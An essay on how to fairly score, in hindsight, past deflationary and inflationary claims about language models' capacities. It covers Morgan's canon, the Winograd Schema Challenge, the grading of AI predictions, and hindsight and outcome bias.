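# Judging Past Readings of AI in Hindsight: Sources of Error and the Requirements of a Fair Scorecard

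## Deflationary and inflationary defaults, and what it means to score them

People disagree about what large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are doing when they produce something impressive. Some think a chatbot that answers a hard question has at least partly understood it, while others think much simpler processes produce the answer. The argument has grown since 2020, when GPT-3 became the first such model to attract wide attention, and both sides can now look back on years of earlier judgements and say they were right. A scorecard counts, in retrospect, how often each side's claims turned out right or wrong.

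A language model is a neural network, so it learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how developers train the network on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), then train it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its replies. Because nobody writes the resulting abilities in by hand, people have to test the model to find out what it can do, and the results are often hard to interpret.

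### One answer, two readings

An old riddle shows the difficulty. A father and son are in a car crash, and the father dies. At the hospital, the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. How is that possible? A chatbot given this riddle replies that the surgeon is the boy's mother. One reader will think the chatbot worked out that a surgeon need not be a man. Another will point out that the riddle and its answer have been on the internet for years, and that the program completed a familiar text.

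When a chatbot fails a changed version of the surgeon riddle, deflationary and inflationary readers still disagree about as much as they did when it solved the original. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) reports that chatbots still answered "the mother" when the story had the mother die in the crash, and even when it stressed that the surgeon was male. One user quoted in the paper took this as proof of "pure regurgitation". The paper compares it to a slip that people make. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people say two, although the ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes from this that people cannot reason.

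With evidence like this, people fall back on an interpretive default, the reading of a system's behaviour they presume until evidence decides the matter. A deflationary reading explains the behaviour by simpler processes, without attributing understanding, belief or planning. An inflationary reading attributes at least some such mental capacities to the system. "Capacity" here means any ability or mental property whose presence is in dispute, including arithmetic as well as understanding.

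Philosophers use the same pair of words for whole doctrines. For Grzankowski and colleagues, an inflationist thinks that at least some attributions of mentality to language models are accurate or appropriate, and a deflationist thinks that none are. They add that few writers take the same side on every mental capacity. Most argue about a single capacity, as Emily Bender and Alexander Koller did in 2020 when they denied that language models understand meaning. Grzankowski and colleagues themselves would allow talk of a model's beliefs and desires, in a thin sense of those words, but urge much more caution about consciousness.

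Palminteri and Pistilli (2025), in *The Cognitive Biases Behind Inflationary and Deflationary Claims about Large Language Models*, apply the two labels only to the extremes, with talk of machine consciousness at one end and dismissal of the models as mere trickster artifacts at the other. They suspect that wishful thinking and similar biases contribute to both. A scorer who used their definitions would count far fewer people as inflationary than one who followed Grzankowski and colleagues. Either way, the scorer has to classify statements capacity by capacity, because the people who made them do not fall into two groups.

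### Morgan's canon

The deflationary default has an ancestor in animal psychology. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan ruled that researchers may not explain an animal's action by a "higher psychical faculty" if a lower one is enough to explain it. Morgan's dog could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might have thought the dog had some understanding of how latches work, but Morgan knew that it had first lifted the latch by accident and had learned from the result.

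Morgan defended this rule, which psychologists call Morgan's canon, on evolutionary grounds, though many people take it for a preference for simple explanations. Morgan argued that higher faculties developed out of lower ones, so any given animal may be at a stage where the higher ones have not yet appeared, and a researcher should not assume them without good reason. Morgan also noted that the human-like explanation of an animal's behaviour is often the simplest one available, and that simplicity is no sure sign of truth. The revised edition of 1903 added that the canon does not rule out a higher process where there is independent evidence that the animal has it. With that proviso, the canon is a default about what to presume, which evidence can override.

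Scholars still disagree about how to apply Morgan's canon. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the simplicity reading dominates today, a rival reading treats the canon as a guard against seeing human traits in animals, and several philosophers would like to drop it altogether. The disagreement is partly about what "lower" means. Someone who wants to posit the fewest mental processes will be slow to grant chimpanzees a human-like grasp of causes, while someone who wants to posit the fewest evolutionary changes may grant it readily, since chimpanzees and humans are such close relatives.

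The word is even harder to define for a language model, and Morgan's argument from descent does not apply, because chatbots did not descend from simpler animals. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) proposed a substitute based on the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 thought experiment about a machine that converses perfectly by looking up every reply in a gigantic store of prewritten replies. Philosophers call the machine Blockhead, and almost all agree that it would not be intelligent. Millière and Buckner suggest treating "this model is only a Blockhead" as the null hypothesis, the assumption that stands until evidence refutes it.

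Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, sets a stricter standard. Engineers built these systems and know that they work by statistically predicting tokens. Vannacci holds that this mechanism already explains the systems' behaviour, so anyone who speaks of intelligence must show that the mechanism cannot fully account for that behaviour. Millière and Buckner would dispute part of this argument. They call it a "redescription fallacy" to infer that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else.

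### The case for presuming a mind

Grzankowski and colleagues defend the opposite default. They hold that when something appears to have a mind, the proper first response is to ascribe one to it, though later evidence may defeat the ascription. They give the example of a lifelong pen-pal, whom we could infer had a mind without ever meeting them. It would be arbitrary, they argue, to withdraw that inference just because the letters turned out to come from a machine. They spend most of the paper on two common arguments against ascribing minds to language models, one from failures on altered tasks and one from how the models come about, and find neither decisive.

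In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that by reasonable standards some current systems are generally intelligent. They reached this verdict by applying to machines the default we use for other people, whom we credit with intelligence based on what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the article for philosophers. Maudlin wrote that shoppers can recognize fruit at a glance, but should stop trusting the glance once they learn that many people have been making things that look like fruit. Knowing that an answer came from a human brain is part of the evidence that intelligence produced it, and that evidence is missing for a chatbot.

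Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, made the related reply that similar behaviour can come from very different processes, as when pigeons learn to pick out photographs with people in them. They extended the point to mathematics and kept their deflationary reading despite strong results, describing the proofs that models had found for some open problems by early 2026 as fast search and recombination of known techniques.

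In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro asks readers to imagine that a language model had been found inside an alien probe and that nobody knew how it was built. Gilestro suspects that many readers would then think the same model more likely to be intelligent. Gilestro accepts that a system's history is real evidence, but it is an open question how long that evidence can outweigh what people later learn about the system's behaviour and inner workings. The two camps disagree about this more than about any single result, which explains how both can see the same demonstration as support for their view.

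Each default has a precedent in animal psychology. The deflationary one is Clever Hans, a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. An official inquiry in 1904 found the ability genuine. Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that the psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been using tiny changes in the questioner's expression to tell when to stop tapping.

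The precedent for an inflationary default comes from early experiments on dogs, described in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025). The dogs could not find a treat that an experimenter had moved, inside a container, to a new hiding place, and researchers concluded that dogs cannot keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the container had distracted the dogs, and tests using other methods now suggest that they do have this ability. A deflationary default would have done well with the horse and badly with the dogs, and an inflationary default would have done the reverse.

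### Defaults, claims and forecasts

People often confuse three kinds of statement in these arguments. A default is a policy applied to many cases, such as presuming lookup until shown otherwise. A claim is a verdict on one system, such as "GPT-3, as released in 2020, does not reason about causes". A forecast is a verdict about the future, such as the suggestion that models will match human general intelligence within a few years. Holding one does not commit anyone to the others. Vannacci defends a deflationary default and applies it to the language models of 2026, but also says that general machine intelligence is not impossible in principle, so a more capable model in 2030 would not contradict that position.

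A default is not true or false by itself. A court that presumes innocence has not made a mistake whenever a defendant proves to be guilty, because the presumption is only where the judge starts, and the trial exists to correct it. How well the presumption works depends on the verdicts courts reach under it. A default for reading AI can likewise be scored only through the claims people made under it, because only those claims can be checked against the world.

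A scorer therefore has to know which claims a default produced. Millière and Buckner adopted the Blockhead hypothesis as their starting point in 2024, but after going through the evidence they concluded that language models are more than Blockheads, so their deflationary default did not lead to a deflationary claim. Similarly, when a researcher denies a capacity because a model has just failed a careful test, the denial rests on the test, and someone with the opposite default might well have agreed with it. The informative claims are those that people made while the evidence was still unclear and their default decided the conclusion, but writers seldom say when that was so.

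Scoring past defaults has a practical use, because the first evidence about each new system is thin and people must presume something in the meantime. If one default has mostly led to right answers, that is a reason to start from it next time. Gilestro uses this reasoning to argue that, given what researchers have found inside and outside the models, anyone who flatly denies that they are intelligent must now give a positive argument and can no longer rely on an "inherited default of absence". Mitchell also argues from past results, citing impressive ones that shrank under better controls as a reason to rule out simpler explanations first.

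### The steps of a scorecard

Compiling any such record, however informal, takes the same five steps. Errors can enter at each step, and they do not all favour the same side. The claim that language models cannot do arithmetic will serve as an example.

1. Collect the claims. The scorer gathers what people said about models and arithmetic, and when. A confident denial that later looked foolish is easy to find, because opponents keep quoting it. Denials that held up attract less attention, and so do cautious remarks on either side.

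2. Fix what each claim meant. Which model did the speaker have in mind, how large were the numbers, and could the model use a calculator? Gilestro counts at least five things that writers call an "LLM", from the bare network after its first training to a finished product with tools and memory. Some statements never get past this step. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, give the name "Justaism" to the habit of calling a model "just" a next-token predictor without saying which critical capacity it lacks, and a scorer can do nothing with a remark like that.

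3. Test them. Models receive text in tokens, and a common number such as 99 or 100 may arrive as a single unit, so that a long sum reaches the model in awkward chunks. Voudouris and colleagues report that performance rises greatly when researchers reduce this problem. A tester who had never heard of it would have recorded a lack of arithmetic where much of the fault lay in the format. The opposite mistake is just as easy, since a model can pass a test by having met the same sums in training.

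4. Give the verdicts. Each claim comes out right, wrong or undecided, and the date of the verdict can matter a good deal. Mitchell tells of a 2007 study which found that babies prefer a puppet that helps another up a hill to one that pushes it down. In 2012 a second group traced the preference to a little bounce that the climbing puppet made at the top. The first study's lead author answered with new experiments in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference. A scorer who had closed the books in 2010 would have marked the original claim as right. Scorers of AI claims also know what later models went on to do, which makes it hard to judge an old claim by what its author could have known.

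5. Add them up. Ten claims about arithmetic by one prolific critic might count as ten or as one. The scorer also has to decide whether denying a capacity that a model has weighs the same as crediting it with one that it lacks, since the two mistakes can do different amounts of harm. With the same list of verdicts, different answers to these questions can put a different default in front.

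## Turning a reading into a claim that evidence can settle

Before scorers can mark an old statement about AI right or wrong, they have to know what would have counted against it. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla all say a language model "can't really do arithmetic".

- Ana means that the model gets long sums wrong. This is a behavioural claim. Anyone can settle it by giving the model long sums, once people agree on the conditions.
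- Ben admits that the answers are right, but thinks the model recalls them from its training data without calculating. This is an internal claim. New sums that the model has never met will help, but to be sure what the network does, researchers have to look inside it.
- Carla thinks that arithmetic requires understanding what numbers are, that this takes experience of counting real things, and that a program trained only on text has had none. This is a definitional claim. A later text-trained model could get every sum right without proving Carla wrong, because the conclusion follows from what Carla means by understanding.

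A scorecard can include Ana's claim now, and Ben's once the evidence about internal workings is available. It has to leave out Carla's, because no new model will settle it. Carla may still be right, and philosophers can argue about whether the definition is a good one.

Disputes about AI often start with a claim about a system's behaviour and turn into one about its internal workings. An old criticism of neural networks is that they cannot combine familiar parts systematically, as people do when they understand a new sentence. Millière and Buckner describe a test of this ability called SCAN, in which a network learns commands such as "jump twice" and then has to carry out combinations that it did not meet in training. Early networks did rather badly at SCAN and similar tests, and later ones reached good to perfect scores, so the criticism was wrong as a general claim about behaviour. But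 the critics had also argued that any network that succeeded would just be running a system of symbols and rules underneath. Millière and Buckner think that test scores alone cannot show whether it does. That question is still open, so a scorer would be wrong to mark the whole criticism as refuted.

### Bender and Koller's octopus

The best-known definitional argument about language models comes from Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020. The paper defines meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents they can evoke, where an intent is what a speaker wants to get across. Understanding an expression means getting from the expression to the intent. Intents concern something outside language, such as the window that a speaker wants someone to open. A system trained only to predict text is given expressions but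 never intents, so Bender and Koller argue that it cannot learn how the two are related, however much text it is trained on.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two islands. It knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and it eventually cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, and when the other islander describes her new coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear is chasing her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has no useful answer. Bender and Koller gave the same plea for help to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

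The story adds a behavioural claim to the definitional one. If a system does not know what words refer to, it should eventually misuse language in a way that others could notice. Later models are relevant evidence on this point. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, replies that some models trained only on text can explain how to build a catapult. The essay also cites an early version of GPT-4, reportedly trained on text alone, which worked out how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. A scorer could fairly count the bear example against Bender and Koller. However, they predicted failure on a "sufficiently sensitive test", and a defender can always say that a test the model passed was not sensitive enough.

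Bender and Koller treated another possible test similarly. Some researchers were training translation programs on separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller wrote that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but that it might instead mean accurate translation does not require understanding. The result cannot count as a test of their view until someone says in advance which of the two it would mean.

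None of this bears on the definition. Gyges calls the definitional argument trivially true because if meaning is defined as involving something outside language, and the training data is language, then the data cannot supply meaning. On other accounts, a word's meaning lies at least partly in its patterns of use, which are what a model learns from. Bender and Koller expected this objection and said they had made their definition as general as they could. The two sides disagree about what meaning is, and that disagreement doesn't depend on how much language models have improved since 2020.

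The argument also applies only to systems trained purely to predict text. Bender and Koller allowed that a system with some further link to the world might learn some meaning, for example one trained on computer code that comes with tests pairing inputs with correct outputs. Gyges points out that the leading models since GPT-4 have learned from images as well as text, and from feedback such as whether their code ran. The argument does not cover such models, so their successes and failures are not evidence for or against it.

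In 2021 Bender and several co-authors gave the view a catchier form by calling a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings pieces of language together by probability without reference to meaning. Critics have since said that better models proved the phrase wrong. Bender answered in a May 2026 post that the phrase is a description, not a hypothesis that anyone could disprove.

If so, the phrase does not belong on a scorecard, and neither its critics nor its supporters can use a model's successes or blunders as evidence about it. Gyges complains that people use it less carefully, as a "general-purpose dismissal" of what all large language models can do, including those outside the original argument. Gyges does not count how often this happens, but the complaint suggests a sensible rule, which is to score whoever drew the inference. Someone who wrote in 2023 that chatbots were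 only stochastic parrots, and so would never find a bug in a program, made a claim about behaviour and got it wrong. Bender did not make that claim by helping to coin the phrase.

A description can be inaccurate, though. The 2021 paper said that models stitch language together "haphazardly", and Gyges reads this as a claim about their internal workings, one that research has refuted. The evidence is a 2024 finding that as networks grow, those trained only on text and those trained only on images represent things in increasingly similar ways. This is a good reply if "haphazardly" means without internal order. If it only means without reference to anything outside the text, the claim is again true by definition and the finding doesn't refute it.

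### Arguments from failure and arguments from origin

Grzankowski and colleagues divide deflationary arguments by what they rest on. The "robustness strategy" starts from a model's failures. If the model had a certain capacity, it should succeed on every kind of task for which that capacity is enough. If it fails on some of them, perhaps when a tester changes a few details, the capacity is no longer the best explanation of its successes. The "etiological strategy" starts from how the model came about or how it works. On this argument, a mind is either unnecessary to the explanation or impossible because the model learned to predict text or only multiplies matrices.

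An argument from failure concerns a particular model, so a better model can remove its premise by passing the altered tasks. An argument from origin keeps its premise however well the models perform, since the chatbots of 2026 learned from predicting text, as GPT-3 did. Each new release can therefore lower the score of a critic who relied on failures, but not of one who relied on origins. Anyone who compares their records without noticing this will think the critic who relied on origins had better judgement.

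Some arguments from origin name something missing from a model's training that developers can add. The 2021 parrot paper objected that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that developers now also train models on people's preferences among their answers, and that a model could plausibly learn something about human minds from this. Because their reply depends on how the newer models learn, it would be just as strong if those models performed no better than the old ones.

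Their main complaint is that arguments from origin explain any result afterwards but predict none. In the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use with children, Sally hides a marble and leaves the room, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where Sally will look. If a model takes the test, its training on text can explain either a right or a wrong answer. The hypothesis that the model grasps other people's beliefs predicts that it will also pass other tests of the same ability.

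Grzankowski and colleagues argue that training on text does not itself imply that a model will stumble when the details of the story change, as a deflationist might claim. They trace that prediction to a separate hypothesis, that the model matches surface patterns. Training on text is compatible with both surface matching and a real grasp of beliefs. So if someone who argued from origin also committed to surface matching, the scorer can test that commitment, but otherwise there is nothing to test.

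Many arguments from origin commit what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy: they describe a system in low-level terms and conclude from that alone that it cannot have some capacity. A piano is a collection of hammers striking strings, but it does not follow that it cannot produce harmony. Nor does it follow that a brain cannot think because it is a collection of firing neurons. These descriptions are true, but the argument also needs a reason to think that hammers, neurons or next-token predictions cannot produce the capacity when organised in the right way. An argument that includes such a reason does not commit the fallacy. Bender and Koller at least try to give one, by saying what is missing from the training data and why more text would not help.

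A scorer should not mark "it only predicts the next token" as wrong when a model does something remarkable. If the author also said that such a system could never write a working program, the scorer should mark that claim. Millière and Buckner add that facts about a model's design, size, training data and training objective seldom settle what it can do, because much depends on what it learned during training. To find that out, researchers have to study the trained model's behaviour and internal workings.

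Definitions can also protect inflationary claims. Grzankowski and colleagues allow talk of a model's beliefs in a thin sense, which requires only an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in causing behaviour. They consider the objection that this makes their position trivial, since anyone can pick an account of belief thin enough for a model to satisfy, and they mention an even thinner one on which a chess computer might have beliefs. They answer that their account picks out a real kind of mental state rather than an arbitrary list of conditions. Even if they are right, a point awarded for "models have beliefs" means little unless the scorer writes down which account of belief the claim assumes.

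### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Naming a test in advance and saying what passing it would show may help, but people can still change their minds about the test once a machine has passed it. This happened with the test that Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* in 2012 as an alternative to Turing's test of conversation.

Each question asks what a pronoun refers to. In one, a trophy won't fit in a suitcase "because it's too big", and the machine has to say which is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Because only one word changes, Levesque and colleagues expected statistical tricks not to help much, and they called the test "Google-proof". They claimed that a machine would have to figure out what was going on to do better than guessing. They also accepted Turing's argument that intelligent behaviour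 is enough, and that it is "arbitrary chauvinism" to demand a certain causal history as well. Anyone who holds to the original proposal therefore cannot use the way engineers built a machine to dismiss its success on the test.

The highest score in the 2016 contest was only 58%, and the organisers awarded no prizes, according to their page, NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. Language models then improved quickly. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) list scores of 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November on a standard set of 273 questions. They concluded that solving such questions is not a proxy for commonsense reasoning, let alone for intelligence. Davis and Morgenstern, who co-wrote the paper, were two of the three people who had proposed the test.

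Other people had raised this objection years before any machine passed, which counts against the charge of moving the goalposts that an inflationary reader might make. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques and no understanding. That April the researcher Ed Hovy guessed that a smart graduate student could solve it with the right resources. Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

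Kocijan and colleagues also identify faults in the test that anyone can check, whatever they think of the machines. The rules excluded questions that simple word statistics could answer, such as one about a racecar going fast, but did not say which body of text the statistics should come from. In 2012, Levesque and colleagues had applied much the same standard to another test, captchas, the distorted numbers that websites use to keep programs out. They rejected captchas as a measure of thinking because a program might learn to read them from an enormous database without showing any more general ability.

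Still, Davis and Morgenstern heard these warnings early and went ahead, so the machines' success evidently did change their minds. And a loophole in a test does not show that the winning systems used it. A fair scorecard would record a wrong claim about a test. In 2012 the proposers said that success required figuring out what was going on. Either the 2019 systems did that, or success did not require it. Davis and Morgenstern openly gave up that claim, and anyone who keeps it has to credit those systems with some commonsense reasoning.

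A revision looks more like learning than evasion when the reason for it was on record before the machine passed the test, and when people on both sides can check the flaw. Applying that reason only to unwelcome results looks more like evasion. A critic who discounts the 90% score from 2019 but still quotes the 58% score from 2016 should explain why failure was informative and success was not. A good explanation may be that nearly everyone with ordinary common sense passes, so failing suggests that something is missing, while a machine might pass for other reasons.

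It also matters whether the reviser names a new test and sticks to it. Charles Ortiz suggested in 2013 that systems should have to explain their choice of pronoun, and Kocijan and colleagues think that explanations could help to show how deeply a system understands. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) points out that the questions become even harder to write if the machine picks an explanation from a list, and the answers become harder to grade if it writes its own. Levesque and colleagues had wanted a test that needed no expert judges, but grading free explanations would require them.

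### Predictions that graders can mark either way

Even a claim about observable events can leave the grader a lot of freedom. In March 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, posted seven short predictions for the year. They are forecasts, mostly about the AI industry, but grading them raises the same problem. In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible asterisk for o3, a model OpenAI had announced in December but not released. He later put the score at 7 out of 7 and asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, for a critique. Habryka wrote out the opposite of each prediction, asked which version fitted 2024 better, and gave a score of 3.25.

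| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Habryka's mark | What the wording left open |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at the level of GPT-4 | 0.35 | Whether a range earns credit when the true number is higher (Habryka counted over 20) |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Whether a big advance under another name counts |
| Price wars | 1 | How much price-cutting makes a war |
| Very little moat (lasting advantage over rivals) | 0.8 | Whether similar products or a stable group of leaders matters more |
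| No robust solution to hallucinations (made-up facts) | 1 | Very little |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Whether trials count, and whether "modest" describes the amount or how long it lasts |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | 0.1 | Whether the makers of AI chips count |

Much of the gap comes from the wording. The prediction did not mention chip makers such as Nvidia, and Marcus left them out when counting profits while Habryka included them. Marcus had named GPT-5 as the yardstick, and no GPT-5 appeared. Habryka thought o3 and other models trained to reason at length were a massive advance, whatever their names. If OpenAI had called one of them GPT-5, Marcus's prediction would have looked more like a miss, even with the same technical progress.

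Writing out the opposite of a prediction helps expose predictions that almost any year would confirm. But the grader also chooses how to phrase the opposite, and still has to interpret the events. Habryka defined the opposite of modest adoption as adoption either close to zero or among the fastest of any technology in US history. He judged that adoption had been among the fastest, but Marcus objected that companies had mostly tried AI out rather than adopted it. Habryka accepted that someone else might reasonably give 4 out of 7, but thought 5 would be too generous.

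For 2025 Marcus tightened some of the wording of his predictions. He now defined a "GPT-5 level" model as a "quantum leap forward as judged by community consensus", and he also predicted that no single system would solve more than four tasks on a list he shared with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Graders could still argue about the consensus, but much less about the number of tasks solved.

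Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has forecast accelerating progress since 1990, has a far more disputed record. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wrote that 115 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions had come true and another 12 were off by only a year or two. Counting both groups gives 86%. In 2022 the engineer Dan Luu checked the Wikipedia list of predictions that Diamandis had cited and put their accuracy at 7%. Luu's 2026 post *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* treats both percentages as scores for exactly the same predictions, which is doubtful because the 147 come from Kurzweil's own review of his forecasts. Part of the gap may therefore come from the choice of list.

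Volunteers marked the predictions for *Assessing Kurzweil*, and their result fell between the two. They found slightly more than 10% of the predictions impossible to decide. The write-up called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing his own predictions. It argued that even 30% correct would be well above chance, because these were not simple yes-or-no predictions.

Luu's example of a generous reading is the claim that the designer Buckminster Fuller predicted Bitcoin. Fuller said that the world would get a realistic accounting system for wealth, based on energy, and admirers connect this to Bitcoin because computers use energy to produce it. But wealth in Fuller's system could only increase, which is not true of Bitcoin.

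Sceptics can benefit from loose wording too. Luu examined two remarks by Ed Zitron, a widely cited critic of AI. Zitron said in December 2024 that generative AI products had "effectively been trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year before. Together, the remarks literally imply no change since late 2023, which is plainly false. But each can also be read loosely as allowing a little progress, which makes it hard to say how much progress would refute it. Luu considered the loose reading and still thought the remarks wrong, but a more lenient grader could call them undecided.

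A scorer can measure a statement's ambiguity by showing it to one group of graders and its opposite to another. If 70% of the first group say the statement came true and 60% of the second group say its opposite did, some of that agreement comes from the wording rather than from what happened.

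## How knowing the outcome changes the judgement of earlier claims

People who judge an old claim about AI, even a clearly worded one, know what later systems turned out to do. Psychologists have found that an event seems more predictable once people know it happened than it did beforehand, an effect they call hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) gives the example of a doctor who misses a tumour on an X-ray. A second doctor looks at a later X-ray, on which the tumour is plain, and testifies that the first doctor should have seen it.

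Using the later X-ray to treat the patient is sensible, but Roese and Vohs say it is a mistake to use it to judge what someone could have known earlier. Someone scoring AI claims should use everything researchers have learned since 2020 to decide whether GPT-3 could do arithmetic, but has to set most of that knowledge aside when deciding whether a critic judged well in 2020. Hindsight bias mainly affects the decision about the critic. It may also affect the decision about GPT-3 if an old remark has two possible meanings and the outcome makes one of them seem the natural reading.

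### The experiments of 1975

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people short accounts of historical, political and clinical cases. One described a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some readers saw only the account and estimated how likely each of four endings had been. On average, they put the chance of a British victory at about 34%. Readers who were also told that the British had won put it at about 57%. The effect also appeared when the reported ending was false. Fischhoff told other groups that the Gurkhas had won or that the war had ended in stalemate, and each group rated the ending it was given as more likely than the uninformed readers did.

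Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe two follow-up experiments from the same paper. In one, Fischhoff told participants to ignore the ending and answer as they would have without it. In the other, he asked them to answer as other people who did not know the ending would. The participants' estimates were too high both times, and they seemed unaware that the ending had influenced them.

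Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various results were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao Zedong. After the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered their estimates as closer to the actual events than they had been.

Someone who grades other people's claims about AI is in the position of Fischhoff's readers, and a pundit who looks back on their own record without checking it is in the position of the people who had predicted Nixon's trips. In a study published in 2021, a team that included the psychologist Gilad Feldman repeated one of the 1975 experiments with about 900 participants and found the effect again.

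Knowing the outcome has a real but modest effect on people's judgements. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and people's judgements, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average difference between groups of 0.39 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely answers are spread), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42.

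The two results are similar when put on the same scale. For groups of equal size, a correlation r corresponds to a standardized difference d of 2r/√(1 − r²), so the correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35, close to the other result of 0.39. A difference of 0.39 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of the people who don't know it. If the standard deviation of people's estimates is 20 percentage points, knowing the outcome raises the average estimate by about 8 points.

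An eight-point shift can decide a close call, though it will not make a sensible claim look absurd. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that hindsight bias might change the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome, and that in some conditions it might change nobody's. If a scorecard puts one camp ahead by three claims out of a hundred, and thirty of the hundred were hard to judge, different verdicts on a few of those thirty could reverse the order. Adding more graders would not solve the problem, because they all know the same outcomes and so tend to err in the same direction.

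The bias may be weaker than average in disputes about AI. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events, and larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. Few people who argue about AI are neutral about how it turns out. But both analyses appeared long before GPT-3, so applying their numbers to these disputes is a guess.

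### Three parts of the bias

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into memory distortion, inevitability and foreseeability. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own earlier judgement. In a survey in the summer of 2022, AI researchers' median prediction for when an AI could write a good high-school history essay was 2025. ChatGPT appeared a few months later and could do it. If a researcher who answered 2025 now remembers saying "any day now", only the completed survey form can reveal the distortion.

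Inevitability is the belief that the outcome had to happen, whether or not anyone expected it. For example, someone might say in 2026 that larger networks trained on more text were bound to learn to hold a conversation. But the learning theorist Misha Belkin, in a comment on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *On being wrong about AI*, wrote that the theory of 2010 had suggested such progress should be impossible with any methods in the foreseeable future.

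Foreseeability is the belief that one could have predicted the outcome oneself. When researchers discover that a model saw a test's questions in training, a critic may feel sure they knew all along that the high score came from memorisation. Sometimes a critic did know. Douglas Hofstadter's emailed warning about the Winograd Schema Challenge is dated 2011, and it described fairly well what happened eight years later. But Hofstadter had also expected to wait hundreds of years for anything remotely like a human mind. The AI blog Planned Obsolescence quotes an interview in which he said that the accelerating progress had caught him completely off guard. Someone who had read only the emails could easily credit him with more foresight than he claims.

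People's admissions that they were surprised are better evidence than their claims of foresight, because hindsight bias makes people remember their expectations as closer to the outcome than they were. But Roese and Vohs report that after a failure within their own control, people tend to say they could never have seen it coming, which spares them some blame. Bystanders are more inclined to say they knew it would happen. A researcher whose own theory failed therefore has a motive to remember the outcome as unforeseeable.

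A good explanation makes the bias stronger. According to Roese and Vohs, learning an outcome strengthens people's memory of the facts that fit it. People then connect those facts into a story, and the better the story, the more inevitable the outcome seems. Even a surprising result can increase the bias once someone finds a convincing explanation for it. Both camps in the AI debate have such explanations ready, such as that a model succeeded because of scale or failed because it only matches patterns.

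Hindsight bias therefore favours whichever camp the latest evidence supports. The 1904 inquiry that found no trickery in Clever Hans's performances looks gullible now that we know how the horse got his answers. An early denial that language models could write working programs now looks obtuse. The bias probably works against deflationary critics more often at present, because models have gained many abilities since 2020, but it would work against people who had believed in a famous result if that result turned out to be an artefact.

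### Right for bad reasons, wrong for good ones

Outcome bias is the related error of judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988. In one of their cases, a doctor decides to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Participants who read that the man recovered rated the doctor's thinking as better than those who read that he died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions. Participants whom Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes should not affect these ratings, but outcomes still affected the ratings they gave.

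Hindsight bias changes how likely an outcome seems to have been. Outcome bias, the tendency to judge reasoning by its result, can occur even when everyone knows the odds. A scorer who correctly judges how likely an outcome was can still wrongly assume that a correct claim came from good reasoning.

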